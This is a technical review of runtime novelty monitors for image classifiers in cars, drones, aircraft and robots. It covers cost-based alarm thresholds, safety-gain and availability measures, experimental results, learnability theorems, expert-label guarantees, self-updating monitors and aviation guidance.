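The usual research setting, which accepts 95% of known inputs, requires no estimate of p, the costs or the scores of novel inputs. In the worked example, it puts the threshold at about 1.36, where the monitor misses 8.8% of novel inputs. Per million inputs, there are 88 misses and about 50,000 false alarms. If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the total cost is only 3% above the minimum. If a miss costs 10,000 times as much, the total is 2.7 times the minimum.

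The 95% setting avoids stating a cost ratio, but it still implies one. With the cost rule, one can work backwards to the ratio for which this threshold would be the cheapest:

| Share of inputs that are novel | Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.65 |
| 1 in 100 | 64 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 650 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,500 |

In a test with equal numbers of known and novel inputs, the 95% setting is therefore the best choice only if a miss is less serious than a false alarm, whereas the usual view is that a miss is more serious. These ratios apply only to the example's distributions, but engineers can repeat the calculation with their own estimates. For a system in use, it seems more sensible to start with the number of false alarms per hour that the fallback and its operators can handle, then calculate the resulting miss rate and implied cost ratio for several plausible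 kinds of novelty. If the implied ratio is far below the actual harm of a miss relative to a false alarm, the team needs a better score or a less burdensome fallback, because a stricter threshold would exceed its limit on false alarms.

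## What does a monitor do to the safety and availability of the whole system?

A miss rate and a false-alarm rate describe how well a monitor sorts inputs. The monitor's effect on the safety and availability of a car or an aircraft also depends on how often the classifier is wrong and what the system does after an alarm. A monitor that sorts single images well may therefore still prevent few accidents, or may prevent them only by keeping the system out of use most of the time.

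### Three measures for a whole system

Guerin and colleagues propose three measures, each of which compares two versions of a system. For every test input, they add up the safety of everything that happens afterwards, and separately the system's progress with its task. They then average the differences over all inputs:

- **Safety Gain (SG)** = safety with the monitor − safety without it
- **Residual Hazard (RH)** = safety with a perfect classifier − safety with the real classifier and the monitor
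- **Availability Cost (AC)** = progress without the monitor − progress with it

SG is the part of the unmonitored classifier's hazard that the monitor removes, and RH is the part that remains.

In plain classification, with the simple safety score described earlier, the measures follow from three rates. If e is the classifier's error rate, m is the monitor's miss rate on those errors and a is its false-alarm rate,

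SG = e · (1 − m)

RH = e · m

AC = (1 − e) · a

Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 inputs wrong, and its monitor misses 30 of these errors and rejects 45 of the 900 correct answers. Then the safety gain (SG) is 0.070, the residual hazard (RH) is 0.030 and the availability cost (AC) is 0.045.

RH depends on the classifier as much as on the monitor. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs and its monitor misses 80% of those errors, the system's RH is 0.008. If the classifier is wrong on 10% of inputs and the monitor misses only 10% of the errors, RH is 0.010. The first system lets fewer errors through even though its monitor is far worse, so researchers can't use RH to rank monitors tested with different classifiers.

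Guerin and colleagues first applied the measures to CIFAR-10 pictures with altered lighting, on which their classifier was wrong about 32% of the time. A monitor that used the classifier's own features had an SG of 0.074 and an AC of 0.154. Dividing these by the shares of wrong and right answers shows that it rejected 23% of each, as random rejection would. A second monitor used the features of a separate network, trained to reconstruct pictures. Its SG was higher, at 0.184, but it rejected 45% of the right answers as well as 57% of the wrong ones. Any monitor that rejects enough inputs will have a positive SG, so random rejection at the same rate is a useful comparison.

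### Fewer accidents, but a car that rarely moves

The pedestrian experiment used a driving simulator. A pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and an emergency braking system stops the car if a detector places a pedestrian in the danger zone ahead. The monitor raises an alarm when the contrast of the picture falls too low or when a detected object appears implausibly suddenly, and an alarm also stops the car. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with different image faults, including smoke, sun flare, rain and damaged pixels. They scored the runs in two ways:

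| What the score counts | SG | RH | AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents, and the time the car keeps moving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor does fairly well on the first score. The detector was wrong in about 25% of frames, and the monitor caught three-quarters of these errors with a false-alarm rate of about 9%. It does worse on the second. Without the monitor, 15% of the runs would have ended in an accident. The monitor prevented only half of these accidents and reduced the car's availability by 80%.

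The large loss of availability comes from the rule that the first alarm ends the run. Each run had 220 frames, so a false alarm in frame 20 cuts off the remaining 200. A real car could check the road and drive on, so it would lose much less availability.

The simulated car stops instantly at any alarm, so in the runs that still ended in an accident, the monitor must have raised no alarm before the collision. Its misses were concentrated in those runs, even though it caught most errors overall.

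The sample is small. Fifteen per cent of 53 runs is eight accidents, and the monitor prevented four of them, so the 95% confidence interval for the share prevented is about 16% to 84%. Real cars also need distance to brake, which would make the safety result worse. But other experiments support the finding that tests on recorded inputs can be too optimistic. The survey by Ferreira and colleagues cites experiments by Haq and colleagues in which simulated driving revealed safety violations that offline tests of the same networks had missed.

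An error in one frame often has no consequence, which is another reason the two scores differ. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, describe a system that loses track of a stopped car ahead only after the detector misses it in nine consecutive frames. They calculate that five more misses in a row lead to a crash. Fourteen misses in a row are very unlikely if the detector's errors are independent, but not if it tends to miss the same car in every frame.

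Salvi and colleagues also scored monitors on real road photographs, first for all missed objects and then only for dangerous misses, meaning missed cars in the zone directly ahead. The detector missed something in roughly 40% of the pictures, but made a dangerous miss in only about 0.5%. A neural-network monitor caught most of the dangerous misses but rejected 77% of the pictures without one. Their own monitor, which learns readable rules about weather, scene and light, rejected only 3% of those pictures but caught none of the dangerous misses. They still consider it effective because its AC is low, which seems generous given that its SG is zero. Only the broad pattern is reliable, because the results come from about a dozen dangerous pictures and the sum of SG and RH differs between monitors when it should be the same for one detector on one set of pictures.

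### When rejecting a good answer is dangerous

In the third experiment by Guerin and colleagues, a drone has lost its position and has to land in a city. A network labels every pixel of a camera image with a class such as road, building or tree, and the system then looks for circular landing sites without roads or buildings. The monitor examines each site again at a higher resolution and rejects it if it finds a road or building pixel. If no site is left, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is.

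On 420 images, most with added faults such as fog or motion blur, the monitor caught about 80% of the unsafe sites. The researchers then scored the site where the drone would land, with and without the monitor. The safety gain (SG) was 0.108 and the residual hazard (RH) was 0.212, so the monitor removed only about a third of the hazard.

The difference arises because false alarms can be dangerous here. If the monitor rejects the only good meadow in view, the drone may come down by parachute on a road, and the safety gain for that image is negative. The first score leaves this out because it counts only missed unsafe sites. AC has no role in this experiment, since a drone's only task in an emergency is to land safely. Any harm from a false alarm is therefore a loss of safety, and a stricter threshold could make the landing more dangerous.

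### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues applied the same measures to their runway detector, using 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in its training data. Three monitors ran in series: the approach-cone check and the image-statistics check described earlier, then a box monitor. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures.

| Monitors | Undetected errors (RH) | Right answers rejected (AC) | Errors caught | Accepted images with an error |
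|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Approach cone | 15.6% | 15.9% | 23% | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 16.1% | 15.0% | 20% | 19.9% |
| Boxes | 16.2% | 6.6% | 20% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 48% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors roughly halved the share of images with an undetected error, from 20.2% to 10.5%. They also rejected 31% of all images even though the detector was right on them. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

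Most of the fall in undetected errors came from using the detector less. The monitors caught 48% of the errors by rejecting 41% of the images, but rejecting that many images at random would have caught 41% of the errors. When the system accepted an image, the detector was wrong 17.7% of the time, only slightly less often than without monitors.

The box monitor was the most selective of the three, rejecting 1.7 right answers for each error it caught. Adding the other two monitors caught more errors, but also rejected about 4.3 more right answers for each additional error caught.

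Two features of the test make the system look worse than it might be in practice. About half of the rejected right answers came from the approach-cone check, and these alarms are correct by the system's own rules, though they still count toward AC. The researchers also accepted a detected box only if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the area the two cover together, so some of the "errors" may be boxes that were only slightly misplaced.

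A second experiment added noise, blur, fog or brightness to the images, each at three levels. It used only the other two monitors, because the approach-cone check does not depend on the image.

| Damage | Detector errors | Undetected errors (RH) | Right answers rejected (AC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 0% | 18.4% |
| Light noise | 31.9% | 0% | 67.9% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 0.9% | 67.2% |
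| Light fog | 24.2% | 12.6% | 35.1% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 27.5% | 21.4% |

With heavy noise, the monitors rejected every image, which is sensible when the detector is wrong four times out of five. They also rejected nearly every image with light noise, discarding about two right answers for each wrong one. Dario and colleagues accept such high rejection rates because they expect damaged images to be rare. This is plausible for a broken camera, but light noise may be common enough to matter.

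Frosted blur, which makes an image look as if seen through frosted glass, had the opposite result. At the medium level, the monitors missed 71% of the errors and rejected a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones. The detector was wrong on 41% of the accepted images, compared with 39% of all images, so its answers were slightly less reliable with the monitors than without them. An average over all types of damage would obscure this failure because it would include the zeros for noise.

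### An older benchmark with similar results

An earlier study, *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Arlat and colleagues, 2021), tested three machine-learning monitors on 79 image datasets covering novel classes, noise, anomalies, distributional shifts and adversarial attacks. Overall, the monitors were no more accurate than one that raised alarms at random. On known data, the system did worse with a monitor than without one, because the classifier makes few errors on such data and every false alarm discards a correct answer.

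These monitors are several years old, and newer ones clearly beat chance on many kinds of novelty in the image benchmarks. But the driving and runway results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the problem persists for monitors that have to predict a detector's errors. Salvi and colleagues found that two of the trained monitors they tested improved safety no more than a random monitor did when all missed objects counted.

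### Is it worth acting on the alarms?

*RESCUE* (2026) compares the cost of acting on a monitor's alarms with the cost of never intervening, for robots whose neural networks turn camera images and instructions into movements. With the stronger robot controllers, no type of monitor showed a lower cost than never intervening. With deliberately weakened controllers, one monitor showed a lower cost in three of six tests, and its largest gain came in a setting where the robot failed 34% of the time.

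This fits the cost rule, because when a controller rarely fails, a monitor has few failures to prevent and many chances to interrupt good work. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise the cost of intervention, five of the eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms in the final test. Replacing an immediate stop and reset with a scripted recovery movement reduced the excess cost by a factor of 3 to 13.

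Other experiments had better results. *Dual Stress* (2026) reran 85 simulated collisions that only its own navigation monitor had flagged, this time with full braking from the moment of the alarm, and the robot avoided 82 of them. The test did not include collisions that the monitor missed. The researchers also note that they have not yet compared the result with equally hard braking at moments without an alarm, which might have prevented some of the same collisions.

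*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) tested a monitor that follows objects over time in 100 difficult simulated runs. The vision network failed its safety requirement in 31 of them without any internal sign of trouble, and the monitor detected 29 of these failures. It raised no false alarms in normal runs. With only 31 failures, its true miss rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 21%. The test counted warnings and did not measure how many accidents they would prevent.

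The monitor in that study has an advantage over most others in this section because it uses information about the world that the network does not have. For example, it raises an alarm if a nearby pedestrian disappears from the network's output without having left the scene. This check does not depend on the network's features, but it works only after the network has detected the pedestrian at least once, so it cannot catch an unfamiliar object that the network never detects.

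The survey by Ferreira and colleagues describes another success, in which Cofer and colleagues monitored an aircraft taxiing in simulation. Their four monitors used several sensors and conventional image processing, and kept the aircraft on the runway every time the network would have steered it off. Taxiing is also a favourable case because an aircraft on the ground can brake to a halt, unlike one about to land.

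### Why the two error rates cannot simply be multiplied

The formula RH = e · m is exact if m is the miss rate on this classifier's errors. Engineers often have a different figure, such as an average from a benchmark or from tests with an earlier classifier. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs and its monitor has an average miss rate of 5%. Multiplying the two gives an estimate that 0.05% of inputs lead to an undetected error. But if the monitor misses 40% of this classifier's errors, the true figure is 0.4%, eight times as high.

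Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, analysed this problem for any program with a separate checker. Let e(x) be the probability that the main program fails on input x, and m(x) the probability that the checker misses such a failure. Written with miss rates, their result is

P(undetected error) = average of e(x) × average of m(x) + covariance of e(x) and m(x)

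The covariance is positive if the checker tends to miss failures on the inputs where failures are most likely. In the example, the covariance is 0.35 percentage points, much more than the 0.05% that the multiplication gives.

Such an error can arise from careful testing. Suppose engineers measure the miss rate separately in ordinary light and at dusk, then weight each rate by how common the condition is:

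| Condition | Share of inputs | Classifier's error rate | Monitor's miss rate | Inputs with an undetected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary light | 90% | 0.03% | 1% | 0.0003% |
| Dusk | 10% | 9.7% | 41% | 0.40% |
| All inputs | 100% | 1.0% | 5% (weighted by inputs) | 0.40% |

The weighted miss rate of 5% is correct as an average over conditions, but nearly all the errors happen at dusk. The engineers should have weighted the miss rates by the number of errors in each condition, which would have given 40%. Popov and Strigini warn against this mistake.

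A monitor's misses probably cluster on the inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Both use the same image, so poor light can hide details that either needs. Many monitors also use the classifier's own features, so features that lead to a wrong classification can also cause the monitor to miss the input.

But the covariance can also be negative, and Popov and Strigini stress that nobody knows its sign in advance. The runway data contain examples of both. On undamaged images, the box monitor missed 80% of the detector's errors. The table applies this rate to damaged images and compares the result with what Dario and colleagues measured:

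| Damage | Detector's error rate | Undetected errors predicted by multiplication | Undetected errors measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 65% | 77% |
| Heavy brightening | 60.5% | 49% | 40% |

Multiplication underestimates the hazard for noise and overestimates it for brightness, so it gives neither an upper nor a lower limit. A safety margin that covers one type of damage may therefore not cover another.

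A monitor's miss rate also depends on the classifier it is paired with. Retraining the classifier may change the kind of errors it makes. For example, if the old version was wrong on 1% of inputs and the monitor missed 10% of those errors, 0.1% of inputs led to an undetected error. If the new version is wrong on only 0.5% of inputs but the monitor misses 30% of those errors, undetected errors rise to 0.15% of inputs, so the system is less safe even though the classifier is more accurate. Popov and Strigini show that an improvement to the classifier is certain to help only if it corrects some failures without introducing new ones, which retraining a neural network can rarely guarantee.

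*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) looked for this effect in simulated driving. A neural network drove the car using one set of sensors, while a separate monitor used a laser sensor to detect obstacles and could trigger emergency braking. The researchers saved the network at several stages of training and let each version drive until it crashed. They then replayed the same drives with the monitor and let it brake during the last two seconds before the crash.

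In the experiment, further training of the network that drove the car could make the monitor less effective, because the network's remaining mistakes were harder for the monitor to handle. In some cases, the training reduced crashes when the network drove alone but increased them when the monitor was present. This happened even though the monitor had its own sensor and the test left out accidents that false alarms might cause, such as a rear-end collision after needless braking. The car and the network were primitive, so the experiment shows that the effect can occur but not how common it is.

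Terrosi and colleagues call multiplying two separately measured rates an "illusory" solution. The method is attractive because it takes far less testing than measuring the whole vehicle's accident rate, and because the monitor's rate would seem to remain valid after each network update. But a team that retrains its classifier has to measure the monitor's misses again on the new version's errors, and then check in complete drives or landings whether the alarms still come in time to prevent accidents.

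## Can a low miss rate be guaranteed?

Engineers can guarantee a low false-alarm rate using known inputs alone. To guarantee a low miss rate even on novel inputs they could not collect for a test, they also need either an assumption about those inputs or a steady supply of labels.

### What known inputs alone can guarantee

The conformal test sets the alarm threshold for any novelty score:

1. Set aside some known inputs, say 999, that played no part in building the classifier or the monitor, and compute the novelty score of each.
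2. Compute the novelty score of the new input.
3. Count how many of the 999 scores are at least as high, add one, and divide by 1,000. The result is called the p-value.
4. Raise an alarm if the p-value is 0.05 or less, which means that at most 49 of the 999 scores are as high.

If the new input is a known one from the same source as the other 999, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It therefore has a 5% chance of being among the 50 most unusual, so the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, whatever the score measures. This limit applies to the average over possible held-out sets. For a particular set of 999, the actual rate would usually be between about 3.7% and 6.4%.

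The argument does not involve novel inputs. Even a random score would have the same cap on false alarms, though it would miss 95% of novel inputs at this setting.

Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, reach the same limit with a more elaborate monitor. They train a network that turns random noise into pictures. Run backwards, the network should turn a known picture into numbers that look like independent draws from a normal distribution. The monitor checks whether the numbers follow that distribution and whether they are correlated, and uses the more extreme of the two results as its score.

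They then calibrate this score on known pictures and prove a cap on the false alarm rate. The cap is loose. With 5,000 known pictures, a target of 5% and 95% confidence, it is about 20%, although the rates they measured were close to the target.

Bomatter and colleagues state that the miss rate cannot be controlled without assumptions about how OOD inputs relate to known ones. Their own results show how much detection can vary with the kind of OOD input. The monitor trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.946 on house numbers but only 0.671 on celebrity faces, although the cap on false alarms is the same for both.

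Even the cap on false alarms fails if the known inputs change. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) tested 96 combinations of networks and data collections. Thresholds set on training data for a 10% false-alarm rate produced an average rate of 19.4% on test data, compared with 10.0% for thresholds set on held-out data from the same source as the test inputs.

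### Can any method learn to detect novelty from known inputs?

Learning theorists call OOD detection learnable if some method, given enough known examples, gets close to the lowest achievable error for every kind of novelty that might turn up. Whether such a method exists depends on which combinations of known and OOD inputs they consider possible.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proved that a low miss rate cannot be guaranteed if every combination of known and novel inputs is possible. The difficulty comes from inputs that could be either known or novel. For example, a blurred picture of a distant sign might show either the general overtaking ban, which is in the training data, or the new sign 277.1. The monitor should accept such pictures if most of them show the ban and reject them if most show the new sign. Training pictures of the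 ban contain no information about which is the case, so collecting more of them does not help.

One might hope that the problem disappears when the two groups never overlap. Fang and colleagues proved that it does not, under three assumptions about the monitors that the method can choose from:

- For every input, at least one of the monitors would reject it.
- There is no limit on how many different inputs a monitor can accept.
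- The monitors have a finite VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs that they can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way.

Typical neural networks have a finite VC dimension. In ordinary classification this is normally enough for learning to succeed, but here it isn't.

When familiar and novel inputs don't overlap, detection is learnable if the number of possible inputs is finite and the monitor can represent almost any way of dividing them into familiar and novel. The number of possible digital pictures is finite but enormous. A small colour picture like those in CIFAR-10 has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible pictures has about 7,400 digits. A monitor that accepted only pictures it had already seen would never miss a novel one, but it would reject almost everything.

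#### Fixed and open-ended sample sizes

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) places no restriction on the type of monitor and distinguishes two kinds of learnability. Detection is uniformly learnable if one sample size, fixed in advance, is enough for every case considered. It is non-uniformly learnable if a method always produces a good monitor eventually, but the number of examples it needs varies from case to case, with no upper limit across cases.

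A simplified version of one of their examples shows the difference. Suppose the known inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 except one, all equally common, and every novel input is the excluded number. After 500 examples of known inputs, at least 500 numbers have not appeared, including the excluded one. A monitor that accepts unseen numbers misses every novel input, while one that rejects them raises false alarms on at least about half of the known inputs.

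After 10,000 examples, nearly every known number has appeared, so a monitor that accepts only the numbers that have appeared makes almost no errors. If the numbers ran to a million, 10,000 examples would be far too few. No fixed sample size works for every range, so detection is not uniformly learnable, but it is non-uniformly learnable because engineers can keep collecting examples until the false-alarm rate on fresh known inputs is low enough.

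Even this fails with continuous values, because exact values hardly ever repeat and a novel input could lie anywhere between the known ones. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that no method can guarantee an error rate below g(1 − g) in this case, where g is the share of inputs that are OOD. If one input in ten is OOD, this limit is 9%, hardly better than the 10% error rate from accepting every input.

#### Assumptions that make detection possible

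One way to get a guarantee is to assume that every OOD input is more than some known distance τ from every possible known input. The monitor then accepts anything within τ of a training example. It never misses an OOD input, because none can be that close, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows. This is the nearest-neighbour monitor described earlier, with k = 1 and a threshold based on τ.

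The number of examples needed can be enormous, though. Suppose the known inputs spread evenly through a cube with sides of length 1, τ is 0.1, and distance means the largest difference in any one feature. Each example then covers a cube with sides of length 0.2. Covering the whole region takes at least 25 examples with two features and about 10 million with ten.

The other way out is to assume that the density of one group, meaning how common inputs are around each point, changes gradually. The condition, called Hölder continuity, is

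|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C · |x − y|^γ

where f is the density, and C and γ are constants that the designer has to know beforehand. If the OOD density is smooth, it cannot rise quickly from zero, so OOD inputs are rare close to known ones. For example, suppose there is one feature, C is 2 and γ is 1. Within 0.05 of a known example, the OOD density is at most 0.1. A monitor that accepts only such inputs, over a total length of at most 1, therefore misses at most 10% of OOD inputs. If the known density is smooth instead, the monitor can estimate it and accept only the regions where it is clearly above zero.

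Garov and Chaudhuri also considered the case where known inputs fill a convex region, one without dents or holes. Every point between two known inputs is then safe to accept. The table summarises their results. In every row, the two groups are assumed not to overlap.

| Further assumption | Learnable with an open-ended sample? | Learnable with a fixed sample size? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
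| Known minimum distance | Yes | Yes, if the known region has a known maximum size |
| Smooth density of either group | Yes | Yes, if the known region has a known maximum size |
| Convex known region, at least two features | No | No |
| Convex known region and a known group with a density, at least two features | Yes | No |

#### What the theorems mean in practice

The negative theorems are about worst cases. They rule out promising a miss rate as low as 1.2% for every kind of novelty, but they are consistent with the 1.2% reported earlier for unfamiliar plants. Garov and Chaudhuri suspect that monitors do reasonably well in practice because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties, but they accept that their theorems do not yet fully explain this success.

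The positive theorems are hard to turn into a safety guarantee. The minimum distance depends on novel inputs that nobody has seen, so tests on known inputs cannot confirm it. The distance must also exist in whatever the monitor measures. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, there was almost no gap between dogs and cats in the features the monitor used, even though the animals look different to people. Assuming that the known density is smooth is more modest, but it still requires the further assumption that the groups never overlap.

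Any guaranteed miss rate based on known data alone therefore depends on an assumption about the novel inputs. The guarantee holds only if that assumption is true, so the developer should state and defend the assumption.

### Guarantees from expert labels

Vishwakarma and colleagues replace the assumption about novelty with labels that an expert provides while the system is running. The monitor uses a familiarity score, and the user chooses the highest acceptable miss rate, a. The procedure is:

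1. Start with a threshold so high that every input goes to the expert.
2. Later, send the expert every rejected input and a random share of the accepted ones. The experiments used 20%.
3. After each new label, estimate the miss rate that every possible threshold would have had on the OOD inputs found so far. An accepted OOD input found by a 20% spot check counts five times, because about four others went unchecked.
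4. Add a safety margin to each estimate to get an upper bound on the true miss rate.
5. Choose the lowest threshold whose upper bound is at most a. If there is none, keep sending everything to the expert.

The system looks at the data again after every input and uses the same data to choose the threshold. An ordinary confidence interval, which is valid for a single look, would fail too often under these conditions. The margin used in the proof holds at all times and for all thresholds at once:

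margin = √( (3c/N) · [2 ln ln(3cN/2) + ln(2L/δ)] )

Here N is the number of OOD inputs found so far, L is the number of thresholds the system compares, and δ is the acceptable probability that the guarantee fails. The factor c starts at 1 and grows when the estimate depends on sparse spot checks.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the miss rate then stays at or below a throughout. The proof assumes that inputs arrive independently, that neither the known nor the OOD distribution changes, and that the expert's labels are correct. The guarantee requires no examples of novel inputs in advance and works with any score, but a poor score sends many known inputs to the expert. With a random score, keeping the miss rate at 5% would mean sending 95% of them.

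#### Results

In one simulation, 20% of 100,000 inputs were OOD and the limit on misses was 5%. The score distributions imply that the usual 95% setting would miss about 11% of the OOD inputs. The best threshold within the limit would accept about 89% of known inputs. The adaptive system stayed below 5% misses and gradually approached this optimum, while a version without the safety margin exceeded the limit. The pattern was the same with CIFAR-10 images and a nearest-neighbour score.

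Vishwakarma and colleagues consider the proven margin too pessimistic in practice, so these experiments used a smaller one with constants chosen by simulating coin tosses. They also set δ to 0.2, which corresponds to 80% confidence. With 1,000 possible thresholds, the proven margin after 354 OOD inputs would be about 33 percentage points, compared with about 5 for the margin they used. The experiments are therefore good evidence for the method, but they do not test the version that has the guarantee.

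#### How long the expert has to wait

The expert has to label everything until the margin falls to a. The table below shows how long this took in the simulations for a limit of 5%. The third column is the product of the first two. The last column shows when the miss rate reached the range between 2.5% and 5%, where the monitor is no longer much stricter than necessary.

| Share of inputs that are OOD | Inputs before the first acceptance | OOD inputs among them | Inputs until the monitor is close to the limit |
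|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,770 | 354 | 6,500 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 355 | 17,312 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 353 | 32,473 |
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 354 | 37,534 |

The system needs about 354 OOD inputs before it can accept anything, so rarer novelty means a proportionally longer wait. The main term in the proven waiting time grows as

1 / (g · a²)

where g is the share of inputs that are OOD. Halving the permitted miss rate therefore makes this term four times as large. For g = 0.001 and a = 0.05, it is 400,000 before constants. The proven bound also has a second term, ln(4/δ)/g², which comes to about 3 million inputs when δ is 0.2. This second term is a cautious allowance for the OOD inputs arriving later than expected.

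The table gives a more realistic estimate. If one input in 1,000 is OOD, the system will need about 354,000 inputs to collect 354 OOD ones. An expert who spent one minute labeling each of the 354,000 would need 5,900 hours, or about three years of full-time work, before the monitor accepted its first input. With the proven margin, the system would need roughly 17,000 OOD inputs, which would require about 17 million labels.

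The method therefore suits a service where experts already examine every case and novel inputs are fairly common. It might work in a specialist clinic that receives many unusual scans. It would not suit a car, because it would require labels for hundreds of thousands of encounters and a car on the road could not wait for an answer.

After the first acceptance, engineers can save labels by spot-checking fewer accepted inputs, but they then need more OOD examples for the same margin, which offsets part of the saving. If the monitor misses 5% of OOD inputs, the formula implies that cutting spot checks from 20% to 1% requires about five times as many OOD examples.

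#### When the novelty changes

The guarantee still holds if OOD inputs become more common or the known inputs change, because neither affects the miss rate at a given threshold. If a new kind of OOD input appears, the guarantee no longer applies, because the old labels cover only the old kind.

Vishwakarma and colleagues tested this by switching the OOD inputs halfway through a run from digits, house numbers and textures to pictures that look more like the known ones. Estimates based on only the most recent OOD labels adjusted faster than those based on all earlier labels, which took a long time, but a small window limits how precise the estimate can be. With a window of 5,000 labels, the margin in the experiments could not fall below about 1.4 percentage points, so the estimated miss rate had to stay below 3.6% to keep the upper bound under 5%.

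The system can also check for a change directly. If the estimate minus the margin is above a, the current threshold is almost certainly too low, and the safe response is to send every input to the expert again. This stops the misses but restarts the long wait. Until the change is detected, the miss rate can exceed the limit, and the only evidence comes from spot checks. With 20% spot checks, the first miss the expert sees is, on average, the fifth to occur. If only one input in 1,000 is OOD, filling a window of 5,000 labels with the new kind of OOD input would take at least five million inputs.

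Their proof covers only unchanging distributions, and they leave changing ones to future work. Active monitoring adapts differently, by teaching the network new classes from the labelled alarms, but it does not guarantee a limit on misses.

### Monitors that update themselves without labels

Since labels are expensive, some newer monitors update themselves during operation by storing unlabelled inputs and comparing new ones with them. One design stores the inputs that look most novel, and another stores those that look most familiar. Both select inputs using the monitor's own scores, so its mistakes can affect later decisions.

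Balachandran found that the first design can fail badly. The monitor adds a fixed share of each batch to its memory of novel examples, even if the batch contains no novel inputs. The most unusual known inputs then enter the memory, similar known inputs begin to look novel, and more of them follow. The measurements fit a simple rule:

share of new entries that are wrong = u + v · (share of existing entries that are wrong)

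The share of wrong entries in the memory settles at u/(1 − v), where the two shares are equal, or reaches 100% if that value is 1 or more. With u = 0.05, 10% of the entries end up wrong if v = 0.5, and about 91% if v = 0.945. In the 96 combinations that Balachandran tested, v was between 0.929 and 0.959.

The failure was worst when novel inputs were rare and arrived in bursts, as they often would in a real system. Known inputs then made up more than 90% of the "novel" memory. In streams with bursts and at most 10% novel inputs, the monitor's AUROC was an average of 0.16 lower than without updates, and 0.11 lower when Balachandran repeated the experiment with new random seeds. With its original threshold, the monitor flagged almost nothing, so an operator who watched only the false-alarm rate would have seen an improvement.

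The second design has the more obvious weakness, because novel inputs can enter the memory as known ones and make similar novel inputs look familiar. But the harm was much smaller, an average AUROC loss of about 0.03. Novel inputs were rare in these streams, so few could enter the memory.

Both failures stop if the monitor decides what to store by comparing inputs with a fixed set of known examples. With this rule, wrong entries never exceeded about 11% of the memory in the main experiments. However, updating the memory did not improve detection, so a monitor that never changed would have ranked inputs by novelty just as well.

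An unchanged monitor raises more false alarms as known inputs drift. Balachandran therefore also tested a method that resets the threshold using recent unlabelled inputs and corrects for the estimated share of novel ones. With a false-alarm limit of 10%, this method averaged 4.2% false alarms over 1,695 tests with noticeable drift. But in the median test it caught only about two-thirds of the novel inputs that an ideally set threshold would have caught.

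Some of this loss is unavoidable without labels. When unusual scores become more common, the known inputs may have drifted, or novel inputs may have arrived that look like the most unusual 10% of known ones. If both cases produce the same scores, a method without labels has to choose the same threshold for both.

The limit follows from counting alarms. Let f be the permitted false-alarm rate (here 10%), and let g again be the share of novel inputs in the second case. A threshold that catches a share x of the novel inputs also flags the same share x of the most unusual known ones, so it flags gx + (1 − g)fx of all inputs. In the first case, every one of these alarms is false, so the total must not exceed f. This gives

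x ≤ f / (g + f(1 − g))

With a false-alarm limit of 10%, the method can catch at most 92% of the novel inputs if they make up 1% of the stream, 69% if they make up 5%, and 53% if they make up 10%. These are worst cases, and novelty that looks stranger is easier to catch. But the original threshold, which flags the most unusual 10% of known inputs, would have caught all of these novel inputs. The method has to raise that threshold only because it cannot rule out drift. An expert could tell novelty from drift by labelling some of the unusual inputs.

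## What do safety standards ask of monitors, and what do deployed systems report?

Nobody can guarantee a low miss rate for every kind of novelty, so regulators have to decide what other evidence to accept. Developers are expected to plan for unfamiliar inputs under both Europe's aviation guidance and the main international standard on the limits of driver assistance and automated driving. Both documents start from the risk of the whole aircraft or car, so developers must work out themselves how many misses a monitor may make.

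### Aviation

In March 2024, EASA published Issue 02 of its machine-learning guidance, a non-binding concept paper covering systems that assist people or work alongside them.

EASA expects different responses to an unfamiliar input depending on whether only the network has left its operating conditions or the whole system has. Suppose a landing aid must work in fog, but its camera network can handle only clear daylight. In fog, the rest of the system should take over from the network, perhaps using radio signals from the airport. If the aircraft leaves the conditions the whole landing aid is designed for, EASA expects an alert and a procedure that keep the flight safe.

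Either response depends on detection. EASA wants applicants to build systems that can monitor three things:

- whether the inputs stay within the ODD, in both their range and their distribution
- whether the outputs stay within the specified performance limits
- whether the confidence in each output stays at the specified level

None of these objectives sets a maximum miss rate. EASA acknowledges that checking the limits of the ODD is much harder for images than for a few sensor readings, and names an OOD detector as one technique applicants could consider.

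A deeper difficulty, according to Dario and colleagues, is that engineers often choose machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating conditions. A rule can check an aircraft's angle of approach, but nobody can list everything that may appear on a runway.

EASA deals with gaps in the training data mainly before release. If the data do not cover the whole ODD, or the ODD itself is incomplete, the applicant should correct the problem during development. This would help with sign 277.1 once engineers know about the sign. The monitor still has to detect objects that nobody has thought of as novel during operation.

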